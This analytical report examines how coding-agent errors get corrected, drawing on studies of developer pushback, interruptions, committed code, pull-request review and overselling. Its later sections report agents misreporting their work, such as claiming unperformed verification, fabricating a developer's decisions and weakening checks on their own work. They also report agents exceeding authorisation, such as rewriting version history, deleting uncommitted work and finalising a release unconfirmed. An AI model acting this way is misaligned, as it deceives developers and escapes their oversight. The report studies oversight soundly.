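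A failed test doesn't reliably lead to a repair either. In 367 stages, the last test the agent ran itself had failed. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it, but it had run the same test on the starting code to check in only 23 of those 321. Some of these explanations may have been right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failed test passed the hidden tests for the new feature.

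Agents can also make correct code worse. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang et al., 2026) examined 16,758 runs. Among failures in which the agent had edited the right functions, the most common pattern was that the agent reached correct code and then overwrote it or kept changing it. A study that counted every later edit to the same code as a self-correction would count these failures as successes.

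None of these studies measured self-correction in sessions with real developers. They show that agents can correct a lot before replying, but not how much correction happened before replies in the 20,574 sessions.

### The case for counting only what developers objected to

It makes sense for the pushback rule to leave out errors that the agent repairs before replying. Such an error may make the developer wait a little longer, while an error in the finished work takes effort for the developer to find and explain. Trial and error is also a normal way to program. An agent may run a test expecting it to fail, to see where the problem is, and it would be odd to count this as a departure from what the developer wanted. A count of objections is more useful than a count of failed commands for anyone who wants to know what developers have to deal with.

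The rule also limits guessing about what the developer meant. Unlike a benchmark task, a request in a chat usually doesn't come with tests that define success. When Tang and colleagues inspected 100 early records, they found that the model had sometimes marked an agent's behaviour as a fault when the developer seemed happy with it. For instance, the model might label an extra check as unwanted even though the developer had simply moved on.

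In a later test, they removed the descriptions of the eight rejection categories from the filter and left only its general criterion. The share of records that passed rose from 56.2% to 74.0%. They reviewed 30 of the additional records and judged 27 to be false positives. This is decent evidence that the strict filter removes a lot of noise, but the test is partly circular because, if the definition requires an objection, a real departure that nobody complained about also counts as a false positive.

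This defence works for the number of episodes and the kinds of problem that developers raise, but not for the self-correction rate. If an agent corrects a problem early enough, the developer has nothing to complain about, so the case is missing from the data. In their limitations, Tang and colleagues discuss problems that developers silently worked around, but not problems that agents fixed before replying. They also have no comparison group of departures that developers didn't push back on.

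## How often developers push back or interrupt, and how often agents ask

Tang and colleagues' resolution figures cover only cases where a developer objected, so they don't show how often developers object. Baumann and colleagues measured this in SWE-chat, where a turn is one developer prompt together with the agent's work and reply. In the September 2026 release, developers working with Claude Code pushed back after 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

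Pushback in SWE-chat includes some messages unrelated to any error, so the pushback rate does not show that agents get half their work wrong.

### What counts as pushback

Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, assigned each developer prompt one of four labels after reading the whole conversation up to that point.

| Label | When it applies | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The developer adds missing context, corrects a mistake or changes the requirements | "you changed the wrong file" |
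| Rejection | The developer refuses or reverts the work without saying what to do instead | "undo that" |
| Failure report | The developer says that the result doesn't work | "it's still crashing" |
| No pushback | The developer moves on, asks a question or builds on the result | "good, also add unit tests" |

The first label is the most problematic because it doesn't require the agent to have made a mistake. Another of its examples is "on second thought, skip the tests", which a developer might write to an agent that had done exactly what it was told. The 45.7% therefore includes developers' changes of mind as well as agents' errors.

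Changes of mind probably account for the smaller part of pushback. In the April release, a separate label for whole sessions shows that developers redirected the goal partway through in about 5% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and in 10% of the others. Smaller changes of requirement must be more common, but no published figure shows how common.

The model is also instructed to lean towards pushback in doubtful cases if the prompt contains words such as "broken", "wrong" or "never mind". A developer who writes "the login page is broken" may mean a bug that existed before the agent started. But the instructions list "change the button color to blue" as no pushback, so the model could miss a politely worded correction.

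Interruptions are a separate category because the developer stops the agent before it has finished. In one session, a developer asked the agent to update a README file (a project's introductory document), but it began running installation commands instead. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave plan mode, where it prepares a plan before changing any code. Leaving plan mode makes up only 0.1% of all agent actions. These developers were mostly redirecting a plan before the agent carried it out, rather than stopping a mistake in progress.

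### How reliable the labels are

Two annotators independently labelled 90 prompts to test the categories. They agreed on whether a prompt was pushback in 85 cases (94.4%) and on the exact label in 80 (88.9%). They then settled their disagreements and added ten prompts they had labelled together, for a total of 100 reference answers.

Of the 100 test cases, Qwen3.5-9B matched 79 on the yes-or-no question and 67 on the exact label. GPT-5.4 matched 83 and 74, but Baumann and colleagues chose the cheaper model because each prompt had to be read with the conversation before it. With only 100 cases, the 95% interval for Qwen's yes-or-no accuracy runs from about 70% to 86%.

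That is still much better than the roughly 55% a model would have scored by always giving the same answer. The annotators' raw agreement was 94.4%, and their agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.888. Together, these figures imply that roughly half the test prompts were pushback. If the annotators drew their prompts at random, their labels also put the pushback rate near half, which is decent support for the published figure.

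The effect of the labeling errors depends on their direction. The true pushback rate would be about 25% if all 21% were false alarms, about 67% if all were misses, and about 43% if the model was equally accurate on prompts with and without pushback. The reported 45.7% is too uncertain to quote to a decimal place, and Baumann and colleagues advise further validation before anyone relies on the labels.

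### The April and September releases

Both releases are still in circulation, and their rates differ.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Almost 6,000 | Almost 18,000 |
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Sessions from Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Turns with pushback | 39% | 45.7% |
| Turns with an interruption | 5% | 4.5% |
| Turns with either | 44% | 50.2% |
| Turns in which the agent asks | 1.4% | About 3% |

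The falling share of Claude Code sessions can't explain the change, because both sets of rates cover only Claude Code. A steady rise in pushback over the summer is also an unlikely explanation, because Baumann and colleagues found that rates within the September release were relatively stable from January to September. That period includes the months in the April release.

The added repositories are a more likely cause, since pushback varies a lot with the kind of work. Among the topics Baumann and colleagues identified in English prompts, pushback was highest (74%) for user-interface work and for debugging version-control metadata. Entire's own repository supplied 61% of the prompts in the debugging topic and about 16% of all sessions, so its developers' habits noticeably affect the average.

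Baumann and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026 still gives the April figures of 6,000 sessions and 44% of turns. Tang and colleagues cite 41% for pushback alone, slightly above the 39% in the April text.

### Interruptions and approvals as developers gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's records of Claude Code sessions. Unlike SWE-chat, these include private projects and sessions that never led to a commit. The study shows how supervision differs between new and experienced users, but it does not report a pushback rate.

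Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. The share of sessions in which users let Claude run without any manual approval also rose with experience, from roughly 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise. Developers who approve every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent work alone have to stop it midway. A low interruption rate can therefore reflect close supervision, which makes it a poor measure of how often agents make mistakes.

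There are other possible reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and Claude Code's default settings steer newcomers towards approving each action. The charts also include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

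Developers also interrupt for many reasons besides errors. Claude analysed 500,000 interruptions and found that the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the developer had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the developer wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. In 5%, the developer changed the requirements. Privacy restrictions prevented researchers from reading the underlying conversations, so these shares depend on Claude's interpretation.

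SWE-chat's interruption rate of 4.5% is close to the rate for new users in Anthropic's data, which is a little odd because SWE-chat's users are early adopters. The rate may be low because SWE-chat lacks sessions that a developer stopped and abandoned without a commit.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This decline is compatible with the higher interruption rate among experienced users, because that rate is measured per turn and among the public.

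The study also covers agents that other companies build on Claude. About half of these agents' actions are software engineering. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones as having human involvement. Both figures are upper limits, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none.

### How often agents ask

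The two studies differ on whether agents or developers stop the work more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, developers interrupt in 4.5% of turns and the agent asks in about 3%. In their April release, Baumann and colleagues called it surprising that the agent stopped so rarely.

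Part of the difference probably comes from what each study counts as asking. Baumann and colleagues illustrate agent stops with a tool that pauses the work and offers the developer structured options. The September release contains 8,601 uses of this tool across all agents, or about 3.8 per 100 developer messages. That fits a rate of around 3% if some turns contain several uses. A count of tool uses would miss questions an agent asks at the end of an ordinary reply, such as "Should I also update the tests?"

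Anthropic's category looks broader. Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Other reasons included offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), requesting missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval (11%). The studies also cover different users and periods, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

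In SWE-chat, agents asked questions more often when developers wanted code written or changed (6.8% of turns) than when they wanted it explained or tested (2.7%). Developers also pushed back and interrupted more often in the first case.

More questions from agents would probably prevent only some of the pushback. Tang and colleagues attributed 15.36% of their episodes to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction, where a question might have helped. They attributed 36.49% to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and an agent that ignores a plain instruction has little reason to ask about it. These shares are rough because their judge matched the experts on causes only 72% of the time.

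### Why two rates from overlapping sessions differ ninefold

Tang and colleagues also found 13.2 episodes per 100 developer messages in IDE sessions and 5.1 in CLI sessions. SWE-chat supplied most of those CLI sessions, yet its pushback rate is 45.7%, about nine times the CLI rate.

The shop example shows how this can happen. Suppose the developer sends eight messages: the original request, "the field is in the wrong place", "still wrong", "now it covers the button", "good, add a test", "actually, let's use fixed amounts instead of percentages", "run everything" and "commit it". Under SWE-chat's rules, four of the eight are pushback (the three complaints and the switch to fixed amounts), a rate of 50%. Tang and colleagues would probably record one episode, the misplaced field, for a rate of 0.125 per message. They count each breakdown once, however many complaints it takes, and they wouldn't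 count the switch to fixed amounts because the agent hadn't departed from what the developer asked for.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each difference matters. The table makes the two rates more comparable one step at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Adjustment | Pushback per 100 turns | Episodes per 100 messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
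| None | 45.7 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Use the April release, which Tang and colleagues drew on | 39 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Assume that every CLI episode came from SWE-chat | 39 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| Restore every candidate that the filter rejected | 39 | 16.9 | 2.3 |

The third row tests the effect of the sample. About 5,680 CLI episodes at 5.1 per 100 messages imply some 111,000 developer messages, but SWE-chat's April release had only about 63,000. Even if the other CLI sessions contained no episodes, the rate within SWE-chat would be only about 9 per 100 messages. Differences in the sample, including the choice of release, can therefore explain at most about half of the ninefold ratio, reducing it to 4.3.

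The last row restores all the CLI candidates that the second-pass filter removed; the filter had kept 53.4%. This far overcounts objections, since many of the restored candidates involved none, yet the ratio is still 2.3. The remaining difference must come from the first pass's stricter rules, repeated complaints about one problem, and errors or omissions by the models.

In *Programming by Chat*, Tang and colleagues labelled 74,998 developer messages from IDE sessions, drawn from the same source as their later IDE episodes. Of these messages, 24.00% reported a failure and 7.21% redirected an agent whose output ran but didn't do what the developer intended. A message could have both labels, so between 24.0% and 31.2% were corrective in at least one of these ways, which is 1.8 to 2.4 times the rate of 13.2 episodes per 100 messages.

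Counting messages instead of episodes, and using a somewhat broader definition, therefore roughly doubles the rate in IDE sessions. Repeated complaints explain only part of the increase. Messages saying that an earlier fix had failed made up 3.76% of the total, or about one in six failure reports. The model's labels also contain errors. Its average F1 score, which combines missed labels and false alarms, was 0.802 against human annotations.

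The larger gap in CLI sessions may be related to their length. One in twenty CLI sessions has 59 or more developer messages, while one in twenty IDE sessions has 25 or more. The extracting model read each session as a whole and was told to keep its list short, so it may have merged or missed more items in long sessions. Human reviewers rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2, but they checked only 30 sessions. Matching the two teams' labels on the sessions they share would show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

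Until somebody does that, comparing rates from different studies can't show whether IDE or CLI agents draw more objections. Tang and colleagues applied one method to both settings and found 2.6 times as many episodes per message in IDE sessions, whereas comparing the 24% to 31% from *Programming by Chat* with SWE-chat's 45.7% would suggest that CLI agents draw more objections.

The table lists what each rate counts and what it divides by.

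| Source | Measure | Unit counted | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues, September | Pushback | Turn followed by pushback | Claude Code turns | 45.7% |
| Baumann and colleagues, September | Interruption | Interrupted turn | Claude Code turns | 4.5% |
| Baumann and colleagues, September | Pushback or interruption | Turn with either | Claude Code turns | 50.2% |
| Baumann and colleagues, September | Agent asks for clarification | Turn with a question | Claude Code turns | About 3% |
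| Anthropic | Interruption | Interrupted turn | Turns by users with around 10 sessions | 5% |
| Anthropic | Interruption | Interrupted turn | Turns by more experienced users | Around 9% |
| Anthropic | Full auto-approval | Session | Sessions by users with fewer than 50 sessions | Roughly 20% |
| Anthropic | Full auto-approval | Session | Sessions by users with 750 sessions | Over 40% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misalignment, IDE | Episode | Developer messages | 0.132 per message |
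| Tang and colleagues | Misalignment, CLI | Episode | Developer messages | 0.051 per message |
| Tang and colleagues, *Programming by Chat* | Failure report | Message | IDE developer messages | 24.00% |
| Tang and colleagues, *Programming by Chat* | Redirection of working but unwanted output | Message | IDE developer messages | 7.21% |

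## Errors fixed silently or never noticed

A developer who doesn't object may be satisfied with the agent's work, may have repaired it by hand, or may have missed a mistake. These cases look the same in a conversation log, so silence can be mistaken for approval. For example, a Stanford web page that presents Baumann and colleagues' SWE-chat data as a benchmark counts a response as "accepted" whenever the developer's next message doesn't push back. To find silent repairs and missed mistakes, researchers need evidence from outside the chat, such as the committed code, or checks that don't depend on a complaint.

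### Code that never reaches the commit

Baumann and colleagues replayed each agent's edits, tagging the lines that were in the file before the session as "base" and the agent's new lines as "agent". They then looked for each agent line in the version that the developer committed. If an agent line was missing, either the agent had replaced it in a later edit or the developer had changed or dropped it.

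Suppose the agent in the shop example writes 100 lines in total and replaces eight of them before it finishes, which leaves 92. The developer deletes 30, rewrites three and commits the other 59. The agent's *coding efficiency* is 59%, the share of all the lines it wrote that reached the commit. Its *code survival rate* is 64%, the share of the 92 remaining lines that reached the commit.

These invented numbers are close to the real averages. In the table, vibe coding means that the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and collaborative coding means that the agent and the human both contributed. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other three.

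| What happened to the agent's lines | All | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Agent overwrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Developer deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Developer rewrote them | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

Developers removed or rewrote about 32.5% of the lines, while agents overwrote 8.1%. Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically overwrite their own code because the developer has pushed back and asked for a new version, so much of the 8.1% is correction after pushback rather than self-correction.

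A deletion doesn't necessarily mean the agent made an error, because the category covers any agent line that the developer chose not to commit. A developer might ask for three versions of a page and keep one, throw away a script that has done its job, or drop a feature after seeing it. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether the code was gone. In 92 cases it didn't reappear in the commit in any form, in four it reappeared with few changes, and in four the committed code resembled the agent's draft. If the same 8% applied to all deleted lines, the share of agent code that developers used in some form would rise from 59.4% to about 62%. The audit is good evidence that moved code is rarely miscounted as deleted, but it doesn't show why developers deleted the lines.

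Baumann and colleagues also don't report how often a deletion followed a complaint, so it's unclear how many of the deletions were silent. Lines are a poor unit for counting corrections too, because discarding one unwanted 500-line file counts as much as 500 separate one-line repairs.

The table probably misses some of the most thorough corrections. It covers only sessions whose lines Baumann and colleagues could match unambiguously to a commit (47.7% of the total), and it excludes the quarter of all sessions that were "human-only", meaning the agent wrote none of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues describe the agent's role in these sessions as explaining code, debugging or handling version control. But a session in which the agent wrote 300 lines and the developer discarded them all would also be human-only, because the definition depends only on what the developer committed.

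Developers kept more of the agent's lines when vibe coding, but Baumann and colleagues point out that this higher survival rate could reflect either better output or less scrutiny.

Counting the deletions and rewrites that silently fixed a mistake would raise the human share of corrections and lower the agent's, but the size of the change can't be calculated from the line counts.

### Sessions that end without a commit

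SWE-chat lacks the sessions in which a developer gave up and committed nothing. Baumann and colleagues worked out how much this could affect their success ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored each recorded session from 0 to 100, with an average of 73.2. If a share *a* of all sessions is missing, and each missing session would have scored zero, the true average is

73.2 × (1 − *a*).

That gives 65.9 if 10% of sessions are missing, 58.6 if 20% are, and 51.2 if 30% are. These missing shares are hypothetical because nobody has counted the abandoned sessions. With almost 18,000 sessions on record, the 30% case would mean about 7,700 more are missing.

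Scoring every missing session as zero is harsh, because a developer who asks the agent to explain a function may commit nothing and still be happy. If 20% of sessions were missing and would have averaged 40 instead, the true average would be 66.6. The ratings are also rough. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two human annotators' scores agreed at only 0.50, and the model's scores agreed with their final ratings at 0.60.

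A developer who abandons a session and writes the code alone has taken over, and one who drops the task leaves the error unfixed. The agent hasn't corrected the problem that ended the session in either case, so including the missing sessions would probably add takeovers and unfixed errors but few self-corrections. This gap should be smaller in the SpecStory exports, which supplied 72% of Tang and colleagues' sessions, because SpecStory saves a conversation whether or not the developer keeps the code, and a later commit can still include the saved file.

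### Corrections during and after code review

Many agents deliver their work as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project. Other developers can comment on it, add their own commits, and then merge or reject it. A correction made at this stage may not appear in the session that produced the code.

According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent pull requests by who reviewed them and who committed to them. The pull requests were from May to July 2025, made by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code in repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the pull request and committed to it. This was also the usual pattern in small projects with more than 30 agent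 pull requests in that period.

Many silent takeovers could happen in those commits, with the developer reading the agent's code, editing a few lines and merging without telling the agent that anything was wrong. But a reviewer's commit might instead add documentation or bring the branch up to date, and the reported figures don't separate such commits from corrections.

Developers merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. Single reviewers mostly handled new features while groups mostly handled fixes, so the similar rates don't show that a second reviewer adds nothing. A merge rate also doesn't measure how much work reviewers did before the merge, because a pull request that a developer half rewrote counts the same as one merged unchanged.

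The rate also depends heavily on the sample. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) draws on repositories with at least 500 stars and also covers Devin and Cursor. Developers had merged 6,774 of its 11,048 closed pull requests, or 61%. No human had commented on 1,249 of the 11,048.

Counting rejected pull requests is an equally poor way to count errors. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a hand-labelled sample in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. Of these, only failing builds or tests point to a fault in the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites another study that found clear agent failures in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests.

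Some errors get through review and are found later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that repaired merged agent work, using five agents' pull requests from 2024 and 2025. Of the 4,505 merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% were followed by a merged fix that touched at least one of the same files. That share fell to 4.5% after Claude Opus 4.8 and human annotators checked whether the fix addressed the specific change. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

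In the same repositories over the same period, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human ones (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute rates are low for both groups, but they leave out repairs that developers committed without a pull request and faults that nobody found within 30 days.

The same agent that wrote the original code opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes, and humans opened 27.4%. The agent's share isn't comparable to the self-correction rate of about 3%, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues recorded who wrote each fix but not who found the fault. If a user reports a bug and a developer tells the agent to repair it, the agent opens the pull request, but in a conversation log the same fix would count as a correction after pushback. The human share is probably too low, because the sample of human pull requests ends on June 28, 2025, a month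 before the agent sample does. For more than half of the merges, the 30-day window ran past June 28, so human fixes after that date couldn't be counted.

Fixes that people make by hand during or after review would add to the human share of corrections, as silent edits before a commit do. Fixes that an agent wrote could count as either human or agent corrections, depending on who noticed the problem.

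### Reports of success that the logs contradict

In the cases so far, the developer noticed the problem. But an agent can also claim to have done more than it has, and the developer may believe it. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* compares what agents told developers with the logs of 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work.

The judge, Claude Opus 5, collected the agent's statements in each session about what it had done, what worked and what it had checked. It then searched the transcript for evidence, such as test results and error messages. A statement counted as overselling if the evidence contradicted it, or if the agent said it had verified something it had never tested. Statements didn't count if the agent had mentioned the specific gap or couldn't have known the truth.

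The judge marked a case as severe if the conduct was blatant and persistent, or if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one case that was not severe, an agent listed a link in a web page's sidebar as verified, although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The claim was a reasonable guess, since the agent had written the link and deployed it successfully, but the agent reported it as something it had checked.

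Transluce concentrated on avoiding false alarms among the severe cases. It ran the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, read the cases marked severe, compared the judge's verdicts with a small hand-labelled set, and rewrote the instructions where they failed. It then used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to argue against every severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. This approach is sensible, but Transluce doesn't report how often the judge matched the hand labels. The second model also reviewed only severe verdicts, so the rate of severe cases is better supported than the much higher rate of overselling at any level.

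| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The commonly quoted rate of about 2% applies only to SWE-chat. Transluce's conclusion applies it to all 8,600 sessions, but the rate across both sets is about 1.1%. Also, 78% of the SWE-chat sessions ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. Overselling of any kind differed sixfold between the two sets, which suggests that the rate depends a lot on who is using the agent and for what.

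Transluce also looked for agents that weakened a check on their own work without permission, and found severe cases in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions.

The judge didn't need a complaint to identify an error, so it could find errors that no developer had raised. It also found some that developers did raise. In one severe case, a tool for asking the developer questions returned sixteen empty answers, and the agent wrote down a dozen decisions as if the developer had made them. When the developer asked where the answers had come from, the agent admitted that it had made them up. Transluce doesn't report how many of the oversold claims developers caught. Its judge also had to count a false claim even if the agent later withdrew it, so the 34.7% may include some claims that agents corrected themselves.

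A comparison with Tang and colleagues' data weakly suggests that many of these claims go unchallenged. About 3,640 of their episodes involve inaccurate self-reporting. Even if each came from a different session, at most 18% of their 20,574 sessions would contain one. That is about half the share in which Transluce's judge found overselling. The samples and definitions differ, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how many claims go unchallenged.

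### Failures that draw no complaint

The broadest count of unnoticed failures comes from ordinary chatbot use. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that 62,557 of them had gone wrong in some way. In 79% of these failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the user did, and 9% were mixed. In a typical invisible failure, the user accepts a confident wrong answer or gets a plausible reply to a question they didn't ask.

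The 79% figure shouldn't be applied to coding agents. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, leaving no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Of the ten most common subjects, software development was also the most strongly associated with visible failure. Potts and Sudhof suggest this is because programmers can check the result and are inclined to speak up.

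Potts and Sudhof tested whether the pattern persisted in newer models by giving 2,000 of the original prompts to four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and the large majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is informative, but the high share of invisible failures was close to inevitable, because all 2,000 were single-message conversations and no user saw the new replies.

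For coding agents, security scans offer more direct evidence of errors that no one caught. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches source code for known risky patterns, on each repository before and after every commit. They counted the new findings in files the commit had changed.

| Who wrote the committed code | New findings per 1,000 added lines | Findings removed per 1,000 added lines |
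|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Human and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Semgrep, which checks code for risky patterns, reported about one finding per 2,100 lines in vibe-coded commits, nearly four times the rate in human-only ones. Nobody had corrected these patterns by the time the developer committed the code, though the developer may have known about them and not minded. A third of all findings came from a single rule about build scripts that refer to outside components by a movable label, which many projects do routinely. A Semgrep match also doesn't establish that an attacker could exploit the code.

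Large human-only commits may also skew the comparison between the groups. The rate for all commits together was 0.13. If that is an average over all added lines, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of the lines, even though 41.1% of sessions were vibe-coded. Most of the lines must then have come from human-only commits, some of them presumably very large. Bulk additions such as data files or copied libraries would contain few findings per line and make the human rate misleadingly low. The fourfold gap is a reason to scan agent-written code, but it is weak evidence of how much more carefully people write.

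### How the missing cases change the balance

Errors that nobody fixed lower both human correction and self-correction as shares of all errors, but they don't affect the split between the two, which covers only fixed errors. The episode counts also omit developers' silent fixes and the repairs agents make before they reply. Counting the silent fixes would raise the human share, and counting the repairs would raise the agent share.

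The next table adds invented counts of missing cases to Tang and colleagues' 1,504 visible resolutions. The human column combines takeovers with corrections made after pushback.

| Cases added | Human correction | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,500 errors that nobody fixed | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,500 silent fixes by developers | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,500 silent fixes by developers and 1,500 early fixes by agents | 65.7% | 34.3% |

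The human share of corrections is already so high that counting developers' silent fixes would hardly raise it, but counting agents' early fixes could lower it a great deal. If agents make more than one uncounted self-correction for about every 32 silent fixes by developers, their true share is above the published 2.99%. That seems likely for technical errors, since agents repaired many of them during benchmark runs. For a misplaced field or a misread request, agents may well make fewer early repairs than that, so the published share could be too high.

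## Whether the figures show a continuing need for oversight

Tang and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their counts. They argue that coding agents have done little lasting damage partly because developers were watching, and that this protection will weaken as agents work alone for longer. The argument has four steps:

1. Most episodes (90.50%) cost the developer only effort or trust and left the system undamaged.
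2. Most visible resolutions followed pushback.
3. Developers are therefore absorbing the cost of errors as they happen, before the errors spread through the project or beyond it.
4. Developers can supervise this closely in an editor, but will struggle to do so when agents run for long stretches or in the background. Low damage so far is therefore no proof that the agents themselves are safe.

The warning about safety is sound, because a developer objected in nearly every episode and the data therefore can't show what agents do when nobody is there to object. But with so few episodes for comparison, they also can't establish that the objections kept the damage low.

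The two percentages also describe largely different episodes. About 14,590 episodes led only to lost effort or trust, while 1,376 in the whole dataset have a recorded fix after pushback. Even if all 1,376 were in the first group, more than 90% of that group would have no recorded fix. Developers may have contained the harm in those cases too, or the errors may have been harmless from the start.

### How much damage the episodes did

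The judge put each episode in one of five severity classes.

| Severity | Episodes (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No cost | 13 | 0.08% |
| Effort or trust only | 14,587 | 90.50% |
| System damage, easily reversed | 1,361 | 8.44% |
| System damage, hard to reverse | 11 | 0.07% |
| Not visible in the log | 146 | 0.91% |

The codebook reserves "effort or trust only" for errors the agent never applied to the code or system, such as a wrong explanation that sends the developer looking in the wrong place. The judge seems to have used the class more loosely. It described the agent that built infinite scrolling instead of page navigation as having changed the website, yet recorded no damage. It also recorded no damage in three-quarters of the episodes with faulty code, although some of that code may have appeared only in the chat.

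The 90.50% share for the effort-only class is one of the less reliable figures in the paper. The judge's severity labels matched the experts' on only 64 of 100 sampled episodes, the lowest accuracy on any axis. If the judge put about 90 of those 100 in the effort-only class, in line with the full dataset, the experts can have agreed on at most 64 of them. Even if the experts also put the other ten episodes in that class, their total would be only about 74. By the same arithmetic, it can't have been much below 55. So the experts probably put between 55% and 74% of the sample in the effort-only class, well below the judge's 90%.

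The experts didn't necessarily see more damage than the judge; they may have chosen "no cost" or "not visible" instead. But when Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the analysis on 500 sessions, one of its main disagreements with GPT-5.4 was over whether an episode had only wasted effort or had caused reversible damage. It seems safe to say that most episodes did no lasting harm, but not that nine in ten left the system untouched.

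The 11 hard-to-reverse cases, five from IDE sessions and six from CLI sessions, matter most to the argument for oversight. In most, the agent went beyond what the developer had authorised. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, another rewrote the project's version history and deleted uncommitted work, and a third downgraded core packages in an environment for training models. In five cases the damage reached something outside the developer's system, and in four it reached the wider project.

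The count of 11 is also uncertain. Tang and colleagues report that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes when Claude repeated the analysis. This supports the claim that such cases are rare, but it can't confirm the published rate of 0.07%. The 2% limit is nearly 30 times that rate, and at 0.07%, Claude's 362 episodes would contain less than one such case.

Pushback offers little protection in these cases because it comes after the damage. A developer who complains that the agent deleted uncommitted work may have no other copy to restore. Requiring approval before certain actions, or blocking them, would help more than a quick complaint.

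### Damage beyond the code in CLI sessions

Tang and colleagues support their forecast about longer unattended work by noting that damage reaches the wider project and external systems more often in CLI sessions than in IDE sessions. In one example, an agent deployed the wrong page to a live website. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages, and the rates use the number of developer messages implied by their published figures, about 79,000 in IDE sessions and 111,000 in CLI sessions.

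| What the agent damaged | IDE episodes | CLI episodes | IDE, per 1,000 messages | CLI, per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the current task | 784 (83.67%) | 256 (58.85%) | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| Wider project, including version history | 119 (12.70%) | 135 (31.03%) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Installed tools and settings | 19 (2.03%) | 10 (2.30%) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| External systems | 15 (1.60%) | 34 (7.82%) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

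The percentages are shares of the damaging episodes in each setting. Damage to the wider project makes up a far larger share in CLI sessions, mainly because those sessions contain so little recorded damage to code. Per developer message, it was slightly less common in CLI sessions than in IDE sessions, while damage to external systems was about 1.6 times as common. There were only 34 cases of external damage against 15, so chance could account for that difference.

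CLI agents look worse when damage is counted by session. Assuming at most one such episode per session, they damaged external systems in roughly 0.4% of sessions, against 0.1% for IDE agents, and the wider project in 1.6%, against 1.0%. CLI sessions are about twice as long, which explains some of the gap, and a single CLI message may also hand over more work. The figures therefore show that damaging CLI errors are more likely than damaging IDE errors to reach beyond the code, but they don't clearly show that delegating more work produces more of this damage.

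### The comparison that the data lack

The need for oversight depends on how often an error would persist if the developer said nothing. Suppose developers object to 100 misplaced form fields and the agent then moves them all. The objections were necessary in only 10 cases if the agent would have noticed the other 90 errors by itself, but in all 100 if it would have noticed none, and the conversation logs would look the same either way.

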